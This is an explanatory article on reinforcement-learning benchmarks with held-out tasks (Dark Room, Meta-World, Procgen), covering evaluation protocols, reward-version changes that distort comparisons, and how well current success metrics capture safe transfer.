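# Reinforcement-learning benchmarks with unseen tasks, and what they show about safe transfer

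## What it means to test an agent on a task it has not seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and learns by trial and error to collect more of them. For a long time, researchers mostly scored agents in the same environment where they had trained. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that widely used benchmarks such as the Atari video games work this way, and that the resulting agents often fail when the environment changes even slightly. In response, benchmarks with held-out tasks train the agent on one set of tasks and score it on others that it first meets at test time. Unseen tasks also matter for safety. A household robot will keep meeting kitchens it never trained in, and it could learn to cook in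 a new one but break many dishes in the process.

### A grid with a hidden goal and hidden hazards

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle of a room of 9 by 9 cells. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. One cell is the goal and gives a reward of 1. Another 25 cells are hazards, and each step onto one brings a penalty of 1. The agent observes only its own coordinates, so it finds the goal and the hazards by stepping on them.

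Dark Room, which has no hazards, comes from *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) still uses it, testing its agents on a 10 by 10 room. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) added hazards in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* and called their version SafeDarkRoom.

In this room, the agent's position is the *state*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from the starting cell to a fixed last step, after which the agent goes back to the start, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. (Many papers discount rewards, so that later ones count for less.) A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the starting state, the length of the episode, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov"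 means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

Each layout of the room is a separate Markov decision process, and so a separate *task*. With a hidden goal and no hazards there are 81 tasks, one for each cell. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) uses 65 of them for training and keeps 16 for evaluation. With one goal and 25 hazards, there are more than 10²² possible layouts of the 81 cells. That is too many to list, so researchers draw tasks from a *task distribution*, a range of layouts with a probability for each. A *held-out task* is one the agent does not train on.

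### Three protocols

"Performance across many tasks" can mean at least three different measurements.

In *multi-task reinforcement learning*, a single policy trains on many tasks, and its score is its average performance on those same tasks. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), which presents a suite of fifty simulated robot-arm tasks, states that this setting has no separate test set. On the grid, the agent would train on 65 goal positions and be scored on its success at the same 65. This fairly tests how many skills one network can hold, but it gives no direct evidence about the other 16 positions.

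The *zero-shot* protocol scores a trained policy on new tasks from the first step. Kirk and colleagues define it strictly, allowing no further training on the test environments and no data from them. Their example is Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, where agents usually train on 200 fixed levels and are then scored on the full range. Requiring zero-shot success is reasonable when the new task is visible from the start. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, assumes that the first state of an episode fully determines which task the agent has to solve. In the dark room, the first state is the same in every layout, so a new agent can do no better than search. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* uses rooms of this kind because they rule out zero-shot success, so any improvement must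 come from learning during the test.

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, and the test gives it some time to adapt. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the unit of testing as a *trial*, a run of several episodes on one task. In a trial of H episodes, the first K are *adaptation episodes*, which don't count toward the score. The score is the expected sum of returns over the remaining episodes, averaged over tasks from the distribution. If K is zero, every episode counts.

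The choice of K varies a good deal. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the robot-arm suite, allows ten adaptation episodes on a test task and then scores three episodes for each goal location. *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows a few exploration episodes and then scores a single episode. A success rate after ten unscored attempts measures a different ability from a success rate counted from the first step, so a reader comparing two papers needs to know which one each reports.

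Researchers can measure the *generalisation gap*, the drop from training performance to test performance, under any protocol with new tasks. Kirk and colleagues advise reporting it alongside the test score, never instead of it, because an agent that acts at random in both settings has a gap of zero.

### How the agent learns which task it faces

Multi-task agents usually get a label that identifies the current task. In Meta-World, this is a one-hot vector, which has a one in the position assigned to the current task and zeros everywhere else. Such a label is of little use on a held-out task, because the network was never trained with a one in that position. Some meta-learning algorithms therefore use task labels in training but not at test time.

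Another way to tell an agent its task is to show it the goal. Meta-World does this in its MT1 setting, where the robot arm's observation includes the goal's coordinates. In the ML1 setting, the physical job is the same, such as pushing a puck to a spot on the table, but the coordinates are blank and the arm must find the spot by trial and error. A third way would be to give an instruction in ordinary language, which McLean and colleagues suggest for future benchmarks.

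*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an earlier comparison by Benjamins and colleagues between agents that could observe the parameters of their environment and agents that trained across the whole range of parameters without seeing them. Observing the parameters did not always help, and how best to give agents this information remains an open question.

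When the agent gets no description of its task, as in the dark room, the task's identity is a hidden part of the state. Beck and colleagues point out that a policy based only on the current cell therefore can't be optimal, because the right move depends on what happened earlier. The agent needs either its whole history or a running estimate of which task it is in.

### Three methods of adaptation

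Later benchmarks keep returning to three methods as points of comparison.

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, adapts by changing the network's weights. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) looked for starting weights, θ, from which ordinary learning is fast. On each training task the agent runs a few episodes and takes a gradient step, a small change of the weights in the direction that improves the return: θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the negative of the expected return and α is the step size. The agent then runs new episodes with θ′, and the algorithm adjusts the original θ to improve performance after the step across all the tasks. At test time only the gradient step on the new task remains. In one experiment a point had to reach an unknown position in a square. Finn and colleagues trained it to do well after one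 step based on 20 runs, then tested it with up to four steps of 40 samples each. It improved sharply after the first step and kept improving. However, every further step needs fresh runs on the new task, and the point's task was easier than the dark room because its reward always reflected its distance from the goal.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) adapts to a new task without changing the network's weights. It uses a recurrent network, which carries a set of internal numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step the network receives its observation, its previous action, the reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and is reset when the task changes. Training maximises reward over a whole trial, meaning all the episodes on one task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*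 (2026) explains that the agent therefore benefits in later episodes from exploring quickly in the first, so nobody has to program the exploration by hand. Duan and colleagues tested this in small mazes with a hidden target. The average successful path took 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. It then rose gradually to about 43 in later episodes, which went beyond the two in each training trial. Occasionally the agent failed to return to a target it had already found and searched for it again.

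*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEARL, a method in which the agent acts on explicit guesses about its task. One network turns the agent's experience so far into a probability distribution over task codes, which are short lists of numbers that stand for what the task might be. The agent draws one code, acts for a whole episode as if it were right, and then updates the distribution with what happened. In the dark room, the agent might draw a code that puts the goal in the upper left, walk there, and revise its guess. Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on a point robot that had to find an unseen goal on a semicircle, with reward only near the goal. The robot began to adapt after five episodes on average. A version that kept a single best guess instead of a distribution could not solve the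 task. Training used a more informative reward than the test did, which made the problem much easier, because learning from such rare rewards across many tasks is very hard.

RL² is also the forerunner of *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which an agent with fixed weights adapts to a new task using its past interactions. Recent work mostly uses larger networks, often transformers, that can take many past episodes as input.

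### Adding a limit on cost

In their original form, all three methods treat a hazard only as a bad reward. In the maze used by Duan and colleagues, for example, the agent gained 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.001 for bumping into a wall, so reaching the target made up for a thousand bumps. That trade-off is harmless when the walls are simulated, but few designers would want to set one for a robot near people.

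A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two apart. Beside the reward, the environment gives a cost signal, and the user sets a *budget*, a limit on the cost that the agent may incur in an episode. The problem is to maximise the expected return subject to an expected episode cost at or below the budget. Moeini and colleagues extend this to a trial of n test episodes on a new task. Write Rₖ for the return of episode k, Cₖ for its cost and δ for the budget:

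maximise E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ], subject to E[Cₖ] ≤ δ for every k from 1 to n.

The condition applies to each episode separately, so a safe tenth episode can't make up for an unsafe first one. It limits the average, so individual episodes may exceed the limit. *Safe transfer* means staying within the constraints on a new task while adapting to it and afterwards.

The first episode is the hardest because the agent can incur cost while finding out what the task is. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) uses an ordinary Dark Room with 100 cells and episodes of 100 steps, where the best plan is to spend the first episode visiting every cell until the agent finds the goal. In the 9 by 9 room with 25 hazards, a full sweep would step on all 25. If the agent stops at the goal and the layout is random, the average cost is 12.5, because each hazard is as likely to come before the goal as after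 it. That is above every budget Moeini and colleagues tested, which ranged from 1 to 10. At a budget of 1, the agent can try only about three unknown cells per episode, so it has to spread its search over many episodes or use knowledge from training about where hazards tend to be.

Free adaptation episodes make this worse. Beck and colleagues observe that a free exploration period encourages risk-taking, because bad outcomes during it don't lower the score. If a benchmark excludes both cost and reward from those episodes, an agent can do most of its damage before scoring starts and still have a perfect record.

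Researchers have taken four approaches to testing agents on new tasks. One is to build a suite of distinct tasks and hold some of them back, as Meta-World does. Another is to generate a task space too large for any agent to memorise. A third, used in work on hidden hazards, scores safety separately from success. A fourth tries to prove mathematically, before the agent acts, that it will stay within its limits. Researchers disagree about whether held-out tasks are really new or merely fall between familiar ones, and whether agents that succeed on them also act safely. They also disagree about how to count violations, since an agent that often exceeds a limit slightly can have the same average violation as one that occasionally exceeds it by a lot.

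## The case for a suite of distinct held-out tasks

Before Meta-World, the tasks in a common test of meta-reinforcement learning differed by a single number, such as the speed or direction in which a simulated legged robot had to run. The robot trained on some values and then faced a new one. Yu and colleagues accept that each direction is technically a separate task, but argue that success on such tests shows little about whether an agent can learn new behaviour. A robot that can run north, east and south already knows how to run, so when the reward favours west, it only has to work out the direction. An agent trained only on tasks this similar has little hope of quickly learning to open a door if it has never come across one.

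Running directions are an example of *parametric variation*, where a few numbers describe how the tasks differ. In *non-parametric variation*, the tasks differ in kind. Reaching for a puck and opening a window differ in this way, because no change in the puck's position turns one task into the other. Yu and colleagues therefore want agents to train on tasks that differ in kind, and then to face test tasks that differ in kind from all the training tasks.

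Tasks can also have too little in common. Earlier researchers had trained single agents on many Atari games, which differ in their visuals, controls and goals, and found that learning one game often interfered with learning another. Meta-learning only works if what is learned on the training tasks helps with new ones. If the tasks share nothing useful, failing a held-out task isn't evidence against the algorithm. A useful suite therefore needs both breadth and shared structure, and most of Meta-World's design choices are attempts to provide both.

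### Fifty jobs for one robot arm

Meta-World has fifty tasks, all performed at a table by a simulated Sawyer robot arm. The arm opens and closes doors, drawers and windows, presses buttons, hammers a nail, dunks a basketball, pushes a mug under a coffee machine and inserts a peg into a hole. Most tasks combine reaching, pushing and grasping in some order. A door turns on a hinge and a drawer slides, but the arm can push or grip either one.

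Within each job, the positions of the objects or goals vary. Each arrangement is technically a separate decision problem, so "open the door" is a family of tasks, but researchers usually call the family a task too. Yu and colleagues varied the positions because, if the door always stood in one place and the drawer in another, a network could memorise which movement belongs to which location. Varying the positions makes this much harder and also makes the tasks overlap. From some starting positions, closing a drawer and pushing a block are almost the same task for the arm, and Yu and colleagues expect such overlaps to help an agent generalise.

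Every task uses the same format for actions and observations, so one network can be used for all of them. An action is four numbers, three for the movement of the hand and one for the force of the gripper's fingers. An observation is 39 numbers. Eighteen describe the current step: three for the position of the hand, one for the opening of the gripper, and seven for each of up to two objects (three for position and four for orientation). Another 18 give the same information for the previous step, and the last three are the coordinates of the goal. Where a task has only one object, or where the agent isn't supposed to see the goal, zeros fill the unused entries. The positions come from the simulator. A real robot would often have to estimate them from camera images, and Yu and colleagues suggest image observations for future work.

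The rewards are also similar across tasks. In the 2021 revision of the paper, they run from 0 to 10 at each step, with 10 for a solved task. In the reaching task, the arm gets 10 when its hand is within 5 centimetres of the target and less the further away it is. Harder tasks combine terms for approaching an object, gripping it and putting it in place. Yu and colleagues checked that an agent could learn each task on its own. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned all fifty at least to some degree, and another, proximal policy optimization (PPO), solved most of them. This check matters because researchers could learn little from an agent's failure on a held-out task that was impossible.

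The benchmark's score is separate from the reward. Because a total reward is hard to interpret, Yu and colleagues define success for each task, usually by distance:

‖o − g‖ < ε,

where o is the position of the object, g is its goal and ε is a small threshold. A pushed puck has to end up within 5 centimetres of its goal, and a button within 2. When the arm pushes a box with a stick, the limit is 12 centimetres, and the gripper must also be holding the stick. A few tasks use other measures. The hammer has to drive the nail more than 9 centimetres into the wood, and the lever has to come within 7.5 degrees of its target angle. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that pass this test.

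### Three levels of difficulty

The easiest meta-learning protocol, ML1, uses a single task and hides the goal from the agent. The agent trains on 50 arrangements of the object and goal and is then tested on 50 others. Yu and colleagues criticise this kind of parametric test, but they keep it as a first level to verify that an algorithm can do what earlier benchmarks required.

ML10 has ten training tasks and five held-out ones: closing a door, opening a drawer, pulling a lever, placing a puck on a shelf and sweeping a puck into a hole. ML45 has 45 training tasks and also holds out five, including closing a box and locking a door. In both protocols the agent gets no label for its task, so it has to identify the task from experience.

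Yu and colleagues chose training tasks to resemble the test tasks. In ML10, the agent learns to open a door and close a drawer, and is then tested on closing a door and opening a drawer. It also learns to sweep a puck off the table before it is tested on sweeping one into a hole. This resemblance gives the algorithms a fair chance, because the training tasks teach skills that are useful in the test. It also limits what a good score can show, because an agent could do well on these five test tasks and still fail at a task that doesn't closely resemble any in training.

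The two multi-task protocols, MT10 and MT50, use ten and fifty tasks and hold none out, but researchers later found the clearest evidence of problems with the benchmark's rewards in these protocols.

### Good training scores and poor test scores

For the 2021 revision, Yu and colleagues trained RL², MAML and PEARL with ten random seeds each, meaning ten separate runs with different random numbers. Their success rates, in per cent, were:

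| Method | ML10 training | ML10 test | ML45 training | ML45 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 39.9 |
| PEARL | 23.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 22.0 |

RL² nearly mastered the ten training tasks of ML10 but solved only about a third of its attempts at the held-out tasks. MAML did far worse on the training tasks but almost as well on the held-out ones. On ML45, RL² led by almost 30 points in training, but MAML did better on the held-out tasks. These results are the paper's best evidence that held-out tasks are worth including, because RL² would have been the clear winner on both benchmarks if agents had been scored only on their training tasks.

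On ML45, PEARL did better on the test tasks than on the training tasks. The five test tasks may have been easier for it than the average of the 45 training tasks, so the result probably doesn't mean that it generalised unusually well. A success rate of 22% is also low in any case.

All of these figures are averages of *maximum* success rates, so they make the methods look better than ordinary averages would. If an agent's success on a task swings between 10% and 40% during training, the maximum is 40%. Success can also peak at different times on different tasks, in which case no single version of the agent matched the average.

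Yu and colleagues also report the ML10 test results inconsistently. Their text gives MAML 35% and RL² 31%, but their table has these figures the other way round. The table is probably right, since the caption to their per-task chart agrees with it and they describe RL² as overtaking MAML later in training. Either way, a four-point difference across only five test tasks would be weak evidence for either method.

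Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods of the time could not generalise effectively to entirely new tasks and did not even learn the training tasks well. They also take these methods' partial success as a sign that ML10 and ML45 are solvable.

An average of about a third could mean that an agent half-learned every held-out task, or that it learned one or two and failed the rest. Later results for individual tasks suggest the second. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025), MAML's final success rate on the test tasks averaged 13.2%. It closed the door in 42% of attempts, swept the puck into the hole in 20%, and opened the drawer in only 4%. It never pulled the lever or placed the puck on the shelf. This agent had 21% success on the training tasks and was weaker than the one Yu and colleagues trained, so the differences between tasks are more informative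 than the success rates themselves.

The paper explains the pattern mainly by similarity between tasks. The agent had learned to open doors, with 80% success, and closing a door involves the same hinge. It had also learned to close drawers, with 55% success, but this hardly helped it open them, probably because the two drawer tasks need different movements. McLean and colleagues describe closing a door or drawer as applying force to it, while opening a drawer also requires grasping. If so, a new task can require a skill the agent hasn't learned, even when the object is familiar.

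The order of the methods also changes from one test task to the next. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranks seven methods on the five ML10 test tasks, averaging each method's rank over the course of training. MAML had the best average rank, although it did not come first on any of the five. The paper's own method, GLiBRL, led on closing the door, RL² led on opening the drawer, and ECET, a transformer-based method, led on the other three. On the shelf task, all seven ranked close to first, so they were mostly tied, probably at or near zero because MAML failed completely on that task in the other experiment.

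### The rewards changed under the same name

Researchers who use a benchmark often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. The comparison is fair only if the benchmark has stayed the same. McLean and colleagues found that Meta-World had gone through many undocumented changes, the most important of which was a new set of reward functions.

The original rewards, now called V1, all came from one reward function for picking up an object and carrying it past a wall. It led the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, go down, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear any walls, move above the goal and go down again. For simpler tasks, the designers removed the steps that weren't needed. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others an agent could improve its reward without reaching a high success rate.

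V2 replaced the V1 rewards with about fifty mostly separate functions. The designers wanted PPO to learn each task within 20 million steps, and it reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50. They also wanted the rewards to be similar in size across tasks. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and rises to about 1,200 per step, while the V2 reward ranges from 0 to 10.

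At some point, V2 overwrote V1 in the benchmark's code, so two papers could both report "MT10" results even though their agents had learned from very different rewards.

McLean and colleagues measured the effect by running several multi-task methods again on both versions. Three of those methods are different ways of sharing one network among many tasks. Soft Modularization learns which parts of the network each task should use. PaCo gives each task some parameters of its own beside a shared set. MOORE, short for Mixture of Orthogonal Experts, keeps several shared representations that are mathematically independent of each other, and combines them differently for each task. The published figures below come from the paper that introduced MOORE, and all are success rates on MT10 in per cent:

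| Method | Published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE's published score is 16.9 points higher than Soft Modularization's, but Soft Modularization was trained on the V1 rewards and MOORE on V2. When both are trained on V2, Soft Modularization scores 84.9 and MOORE 83.2.

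Most of that 18.6-point swing comes from the reward version. Soft Modularization scored 13.1 points higher with V2 than in its published result. The other 5.5 points come from MOORE, which scored lower in the rerun than in its own paper, even though the rewards were the same. The 1.7-point difference in the rerun is too small to prove that Soft Modularization is the better method, but the rerun does remove the reason for thinking that MOORE was much better.

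PaCo's success rate was 73.6% with the V2 rewards and 26.2% with the V1 rewards, so a researcher who tried to reproduce the method with the wrong rewards might well conclude that it didn't work.

The evidence from MT50 is less clear. MOORE's published score is 72.9 and Soft Modularization's is 61.0. In their main comparison, McLean and colleagues report V2 reruns of 65.3 for MOORE and 65.8 for Soft Modularization, which again removes MOORE's lead. But in an appendix they give MOORE's rerun as 72.0, which would leave it about six points ahead. The appendix also lists PaCo's published MT10 score as 71.6 instead of 85.4. The MT10 figures for MOORE and Soft Modularization are the same in both places, so they are the safer example.

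### Why the size of a reward matters

The multi-task methods in this comparison build on SAC, which relies on a *Q-function*, a network that predicts how much future reward the agent will collect if it takes a certain action now. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and target values calculated from the rewards.

Suppose that the correct prediction is 1,000 in one task and 10 in another, and that the network overestimates both by 10%. Its errors are 100 and 1, and their squares are 10,000 and 1. Although the two mistakes are equally serious for the agent's choices, training puts ten thousand times as much weight on the first. The network then improves its predictions mainly for the task with large rewards. Yu and colleagues had warned in their own paper that differences in scale lead algorithms to favour tasks with high rewards.

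The results of McLean and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained a version of SAC, with a separate output for each task, on both the V1 and V2 rewards. Its prediction error was much lower with V2, and its success rate was higher. Every other multi-task method they tested also did better with V2. But the two versions differ in more than scale, because the V1 rewards lead the arm through a set of steps and the V2 rewards mostly don't prescribe the steps. A cleaner experiment would keep the V2 rewards and multiply them by a different constant in each task. McLean and colleagues call the link to the Q-function likely, and it is a good explanation, but their comparison doesn't rule out others.

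Among the meta-learning methods, McLean and colleagues found no statistical difference between MAML with V1, MAML with V2 and RL² with V2 on the held-out tasks of ML10 and ML45. Only RL² with V1 did much worse.

Their explanation is based on how the two methods use rewards. In these experiments, neither used a Q-function. Both compared the rewards the agent collected with a *baseline*, an estimate of what it could have expected, and made actions more likely if they did better than that. The baseline was a linear formula that the algorithm refitted to each new batch of experience. When rewards are large, the baseline is large too, so the difference between them stays moderate. This protects MAML from the large V1 rewards. RL² has the same protection, but it also feeds each reward into its network as an input. The network then receives raw rewards as high as 1,200 alongside coordinates that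 are mostly below 1, which makes it hard to train.

With the V1 rewards, RL² performed as well as Yu and colleagues had reported in the original version of their paper, which also used V1. Its weak early results on new tasks may therefore have had more to do with the size of its inputs than with its ability to adapt. The 2021 revision used V2, so its scores don't have this problem.

### Repairing the benchmark

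McLean and colleagues kept both the V1 and V2 rewards in their version of Meta-World instead of writing a third set, and users can choose between them with a single setting. Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*, part of the benchmark's documentation, describes this setting. It also explains that in older papers, results on environments with names ending in "v1" used the V1 rewards and those ending in "v2" used V2, which only helps where a paper gives the full names. McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers state which version of the software they used and run the older methods themselves instead of copying the numbers.

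For their own experiments, they used ten random seeds and reported *interquartile means* with 95% confidence intervals. An interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few unusual runs can't distort the result. If eight of ten runs reach 80% and two fail completely, the ordinary mean is 64%, while the interquartile mean is 80%, which better describes a typical run. But someone deciding whether to trust the method on a real robot would also want to know about the two failures.

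Users can now also build their own sets of training and test tasks. For example, a researcher could remove every drawer from training and then test the agent on drawers, or vary how closely the training tasks resemble the test tasks. These experiments were hard to run with the fixed sets.

McLean and colleagues added two sets of intermediate size, MT25 and ML25. They built them from 12 tasks that an agent had solved after training on MT50 and 13 that it had not, which leaves room for improvement without making the sets too hard to make progress on. MT25 is also faster to run than MT50, taking about 12 hours rather than 25, while MT10 takes 6. But "solved" and "unsolved" describe what agents could do at the time, so the sets will become easier as methods improve. The labels also come from multi-task training, and a task that is easy to learn directly may still be hard to transfer to.

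McLean and colleagues used the new sets to check how the number of training tasks affects the results. In multi-task learning, the success rate fell as they added tasks, probably because the network had too little capacity for all of them. MAML performed about the same on ML10, ML25 and ML45. This is some evidence against the view that broader training leads to better transfer, since going from 10 tasks to 45 should have helped. But the comparison is imperfect because ML10 and ML45 hold out different tasks, and 45 may still be too few. McLean and colleagues see a gap between ML1, where current methods struggle less, and ML10 and ML45, which have few tasks that differ in kind. They suggest that future benchmarks fill this gap with a wider range of tasks and, for example, different robot bodies.

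### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers report higher scores on the held-out tasks than the 2021 revision did, but the conditions differ from paper to paper.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaBFM, which combines ordinary meta-reinforcement learning with a behaviour foundation model, a network that trains without rewards and learns to pursue many possible objectives. At test time, the agent can either follow the rewards as a normal meta-learner would, or use them to estimate which of its objectives fits the task. MetaBFM reached near-perfect success on six ML1 tasks and did about as well as a strong meta-learning method on the 45 training tasks of ML45. But it failed on the five held-out tasks, whichever way it used the rewards.

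Grigsby and colleagues then tried an easier test. In all 50 environments, they rewarded the arm for reaching a hidden target position, which they chose from places it had already visited while exploring. No such reward had appeared in training. When the agent estimated its objective from the rewards, it kept improving well beyond the two episodes per trial it had trained with. When it simply followed the rewards, its success stayed near chance. So the agent could adapt to a new objective as long as the movements were familiar, but it could not work out a new kind of manipulation. Yu and colleagues drew a very similar distinction in their argument against running directions.

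In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report that their agent achieved over 50% success on the held-out tasks of both ML10 and ML45, beating older methods by up to about 40 percentage points. The agent has two kinds of memory. One is a small network, inside the larger one, that the agent keeps training during each episode. The other stores a summary of every earlier episode.

However, Najar and colleagues let the agent see the goal's coordinates in ML10 and ML45, which removes a large part of the problem. McLean and colleagues hide the goal in all the meta-learning protocols, not only in ML1. The comparison within Najar and colleagues' paper is still fair, because the other methods were evaluated in the same way, but the 50% can't be compared with the 35.8% and 39.9% from 2021 to measure progress.

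Another experiment in the paper makes the result harder to interpret. When Najar and colleagues switched off the updates to the small inner network during the test, performance on ML10 changed little. They explain that when the goal is visible, the agent mainly has to recognise which kind of task it faces, which is easy once it has learned to tell them apart. On the ML1 pushing task, where the goal was hidden, switching off the updates greatly reduced success in the first episode, and the agent still had not caught up after 25 episodes. The updates clearly help when the agent has something to discover, but they can't be the main reason for the high scores on ML10. That advantage must come from some other part of the design or training.

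The highest ML10 success rate among these results is 56.8%, from *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026). Its method, DAMI, uses imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations instead of rewards, and then adapts to each new task by training further on a few examples. On ML45 it succeeded 37.5% of the time, matching the best competing method. Its success rates on its training tasks were 87.2% for ML10 and 79.1% for ML45, so even with demonstrations it did about 30 and 42 points worse on new tasks. Giving a household robot a few demonstrations may be reasonable, but they show the agent what to do, which a meta-learning agent has to find out by trial and error.

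Agents have become very good at new arrangements of a familiar task, but new kinds of task remain hard unless the agent gets extra information. Stronger evidence of progress would need a score well above 40% with hidden goals and no demonstrations, reported with the reward version used.

### What the success rate leaves out

Meta-World's success test checks only whether the object reached its goal. In one task, the arm has to pick up a puck and place it on the other side of a wall. An arm that crashes into the wall and then puts the puck down within 7 centimetres of the goal gets the same score as an arm that lifts the puck cleanly over. The benchmark has no cost signal or budget, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases, however violations are counted.

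A few of the reward functions discourage collisions. The reward for placing a puck on a shelf includes penalties that help the arm avoid the shelf, and the reward for inserting a peg includes similar penalties for the box with the hole. When the arm carries a puck between two bins, the reward guides the gripper over their sides. These terms may teach an agent to be careful in those tasks, but they affect the published score only if they change whether the arm succeeds.

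This kind of guidance became rarer from V1 to V2. The V1 rewards guided the arm to rise high enough to clear any walls. V2's designers didn't want to prescribe movements that the success test doesn't require, and McLean and colleagues give the example of moving up to avoid obstacles. The V2 rewards therefore contain very little information about obstacles. This makes sense for testing whether an agent can find its own solution, but it gives the agent less reason to avoid hitting things.

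Two of ML10's tasks could nevertheless serve as a rudimentary test of safe transfer. Its training tasks include inserting a peg, its held-out tasks include placing a puck on a shelf, and the rewards for both penalise collisions. A researcher could count how often the arm hits the shelf during and after the adaptation episodes to see whether the collision avoidance it learned with the peg carries over.

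## The case for very large generated task spaces

ML10 and ML45 each test an agent on five held-out tasks that people designed by hand. A benchmark designer can instead write a program, called a generator, that produces thousands or millions of tasks. The agent trains on some of them, and the designer then tests it on newly generated tasks that it has almost certainly never seen.

One argument for very large generated task spaces is that agents need variety to learn anything general. An earlier benchmark split the levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* into a training set and a test set. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) write in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents struggled to generalise from the few levels available, which made progress hard to measure.

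There is also a statistical argument. Suppose that an agent either solves a task or fails it completely, and that it can solve a fraction p of all the tasks in some range. If the n test tasks are random draws from this range, the standard error of the measured success rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If an agent can solve a third of the tasks in some range, its score on five of them chosen at random has a standard error of 21 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is less than half a point. A score on five tasks is therefore poor evidence of how the agent would do on others like them. Yu and colleagues also picked ML10's five test tasks deliberately, so the tasks aren't a random sample of any wider range.

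### Levels from seeds

The simplest generators work from a *seed*, a number that fixes all of the program's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. Because different seeds almost always give different levels, researchers can create a training set by listing some seeds and a test set by drawing others.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used this method for CoinRun, a simple platform game they introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of each level and must reach a coin at the far right. The program uses the seed to pick one of three difficulty settings, which influences the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion.

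They trained eight agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply, of which it met about two million. Every agent trained for the same number of steps. The test was zero-shot, and each score is an average over 10,000 episodes. They ran the whole experiment five times with each of two networks, one small and one deeper. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of levels solved:

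| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both agents were almost perfect in training but failed a third of the new levels. The gap between performance on training levels and new ones shrank as the number of training levels grew, and at 4,000 levels it was about 12 points for the small network and 2 for the deeper one.

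The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent sees only the area around it and has to remember where it has been, the deeper network with added memory still had a gap of about 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes. The gap closed at around 128,000. Cobbe and colleagues also narrowed the gap without adding levels. They kept the training set at 500 CoinRun levels, masked random parts of the image, and occasionally replaced the agent's action with a random one.

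Procgen extended this approach to 16 games, the first of which was CoinRun. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and found that closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size. This is surprising, because a larger set is harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues explain that easy levels teach skills that help with harder ones, so an agent that generalises across its training set also does better on that set.

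Another of their experiments shows how misleading training scores can be. They made agents play a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in an Atari game, instead of drawing a random level for each episode. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. Their scores collapsed when the order became random, and Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

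Training on 10,000 levels of every game takes a lot of computation, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 levels per game for routine tests, or 200 on the easier setting. At these sizes, the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels is still large enough to measure. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that standard algorithms such as PPO still had significant gaps in all 16 games.

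Neither benchmark records harm separately from task failure. In CoinRun, touching an obstacle kills the character and ends the level, and the only reward is for the coin. An agent that dies therefore gets the same score as one that stands still until time runs out. Procgen's overall score is an average of returns, so a hazard affects the score only if it reduces the return.

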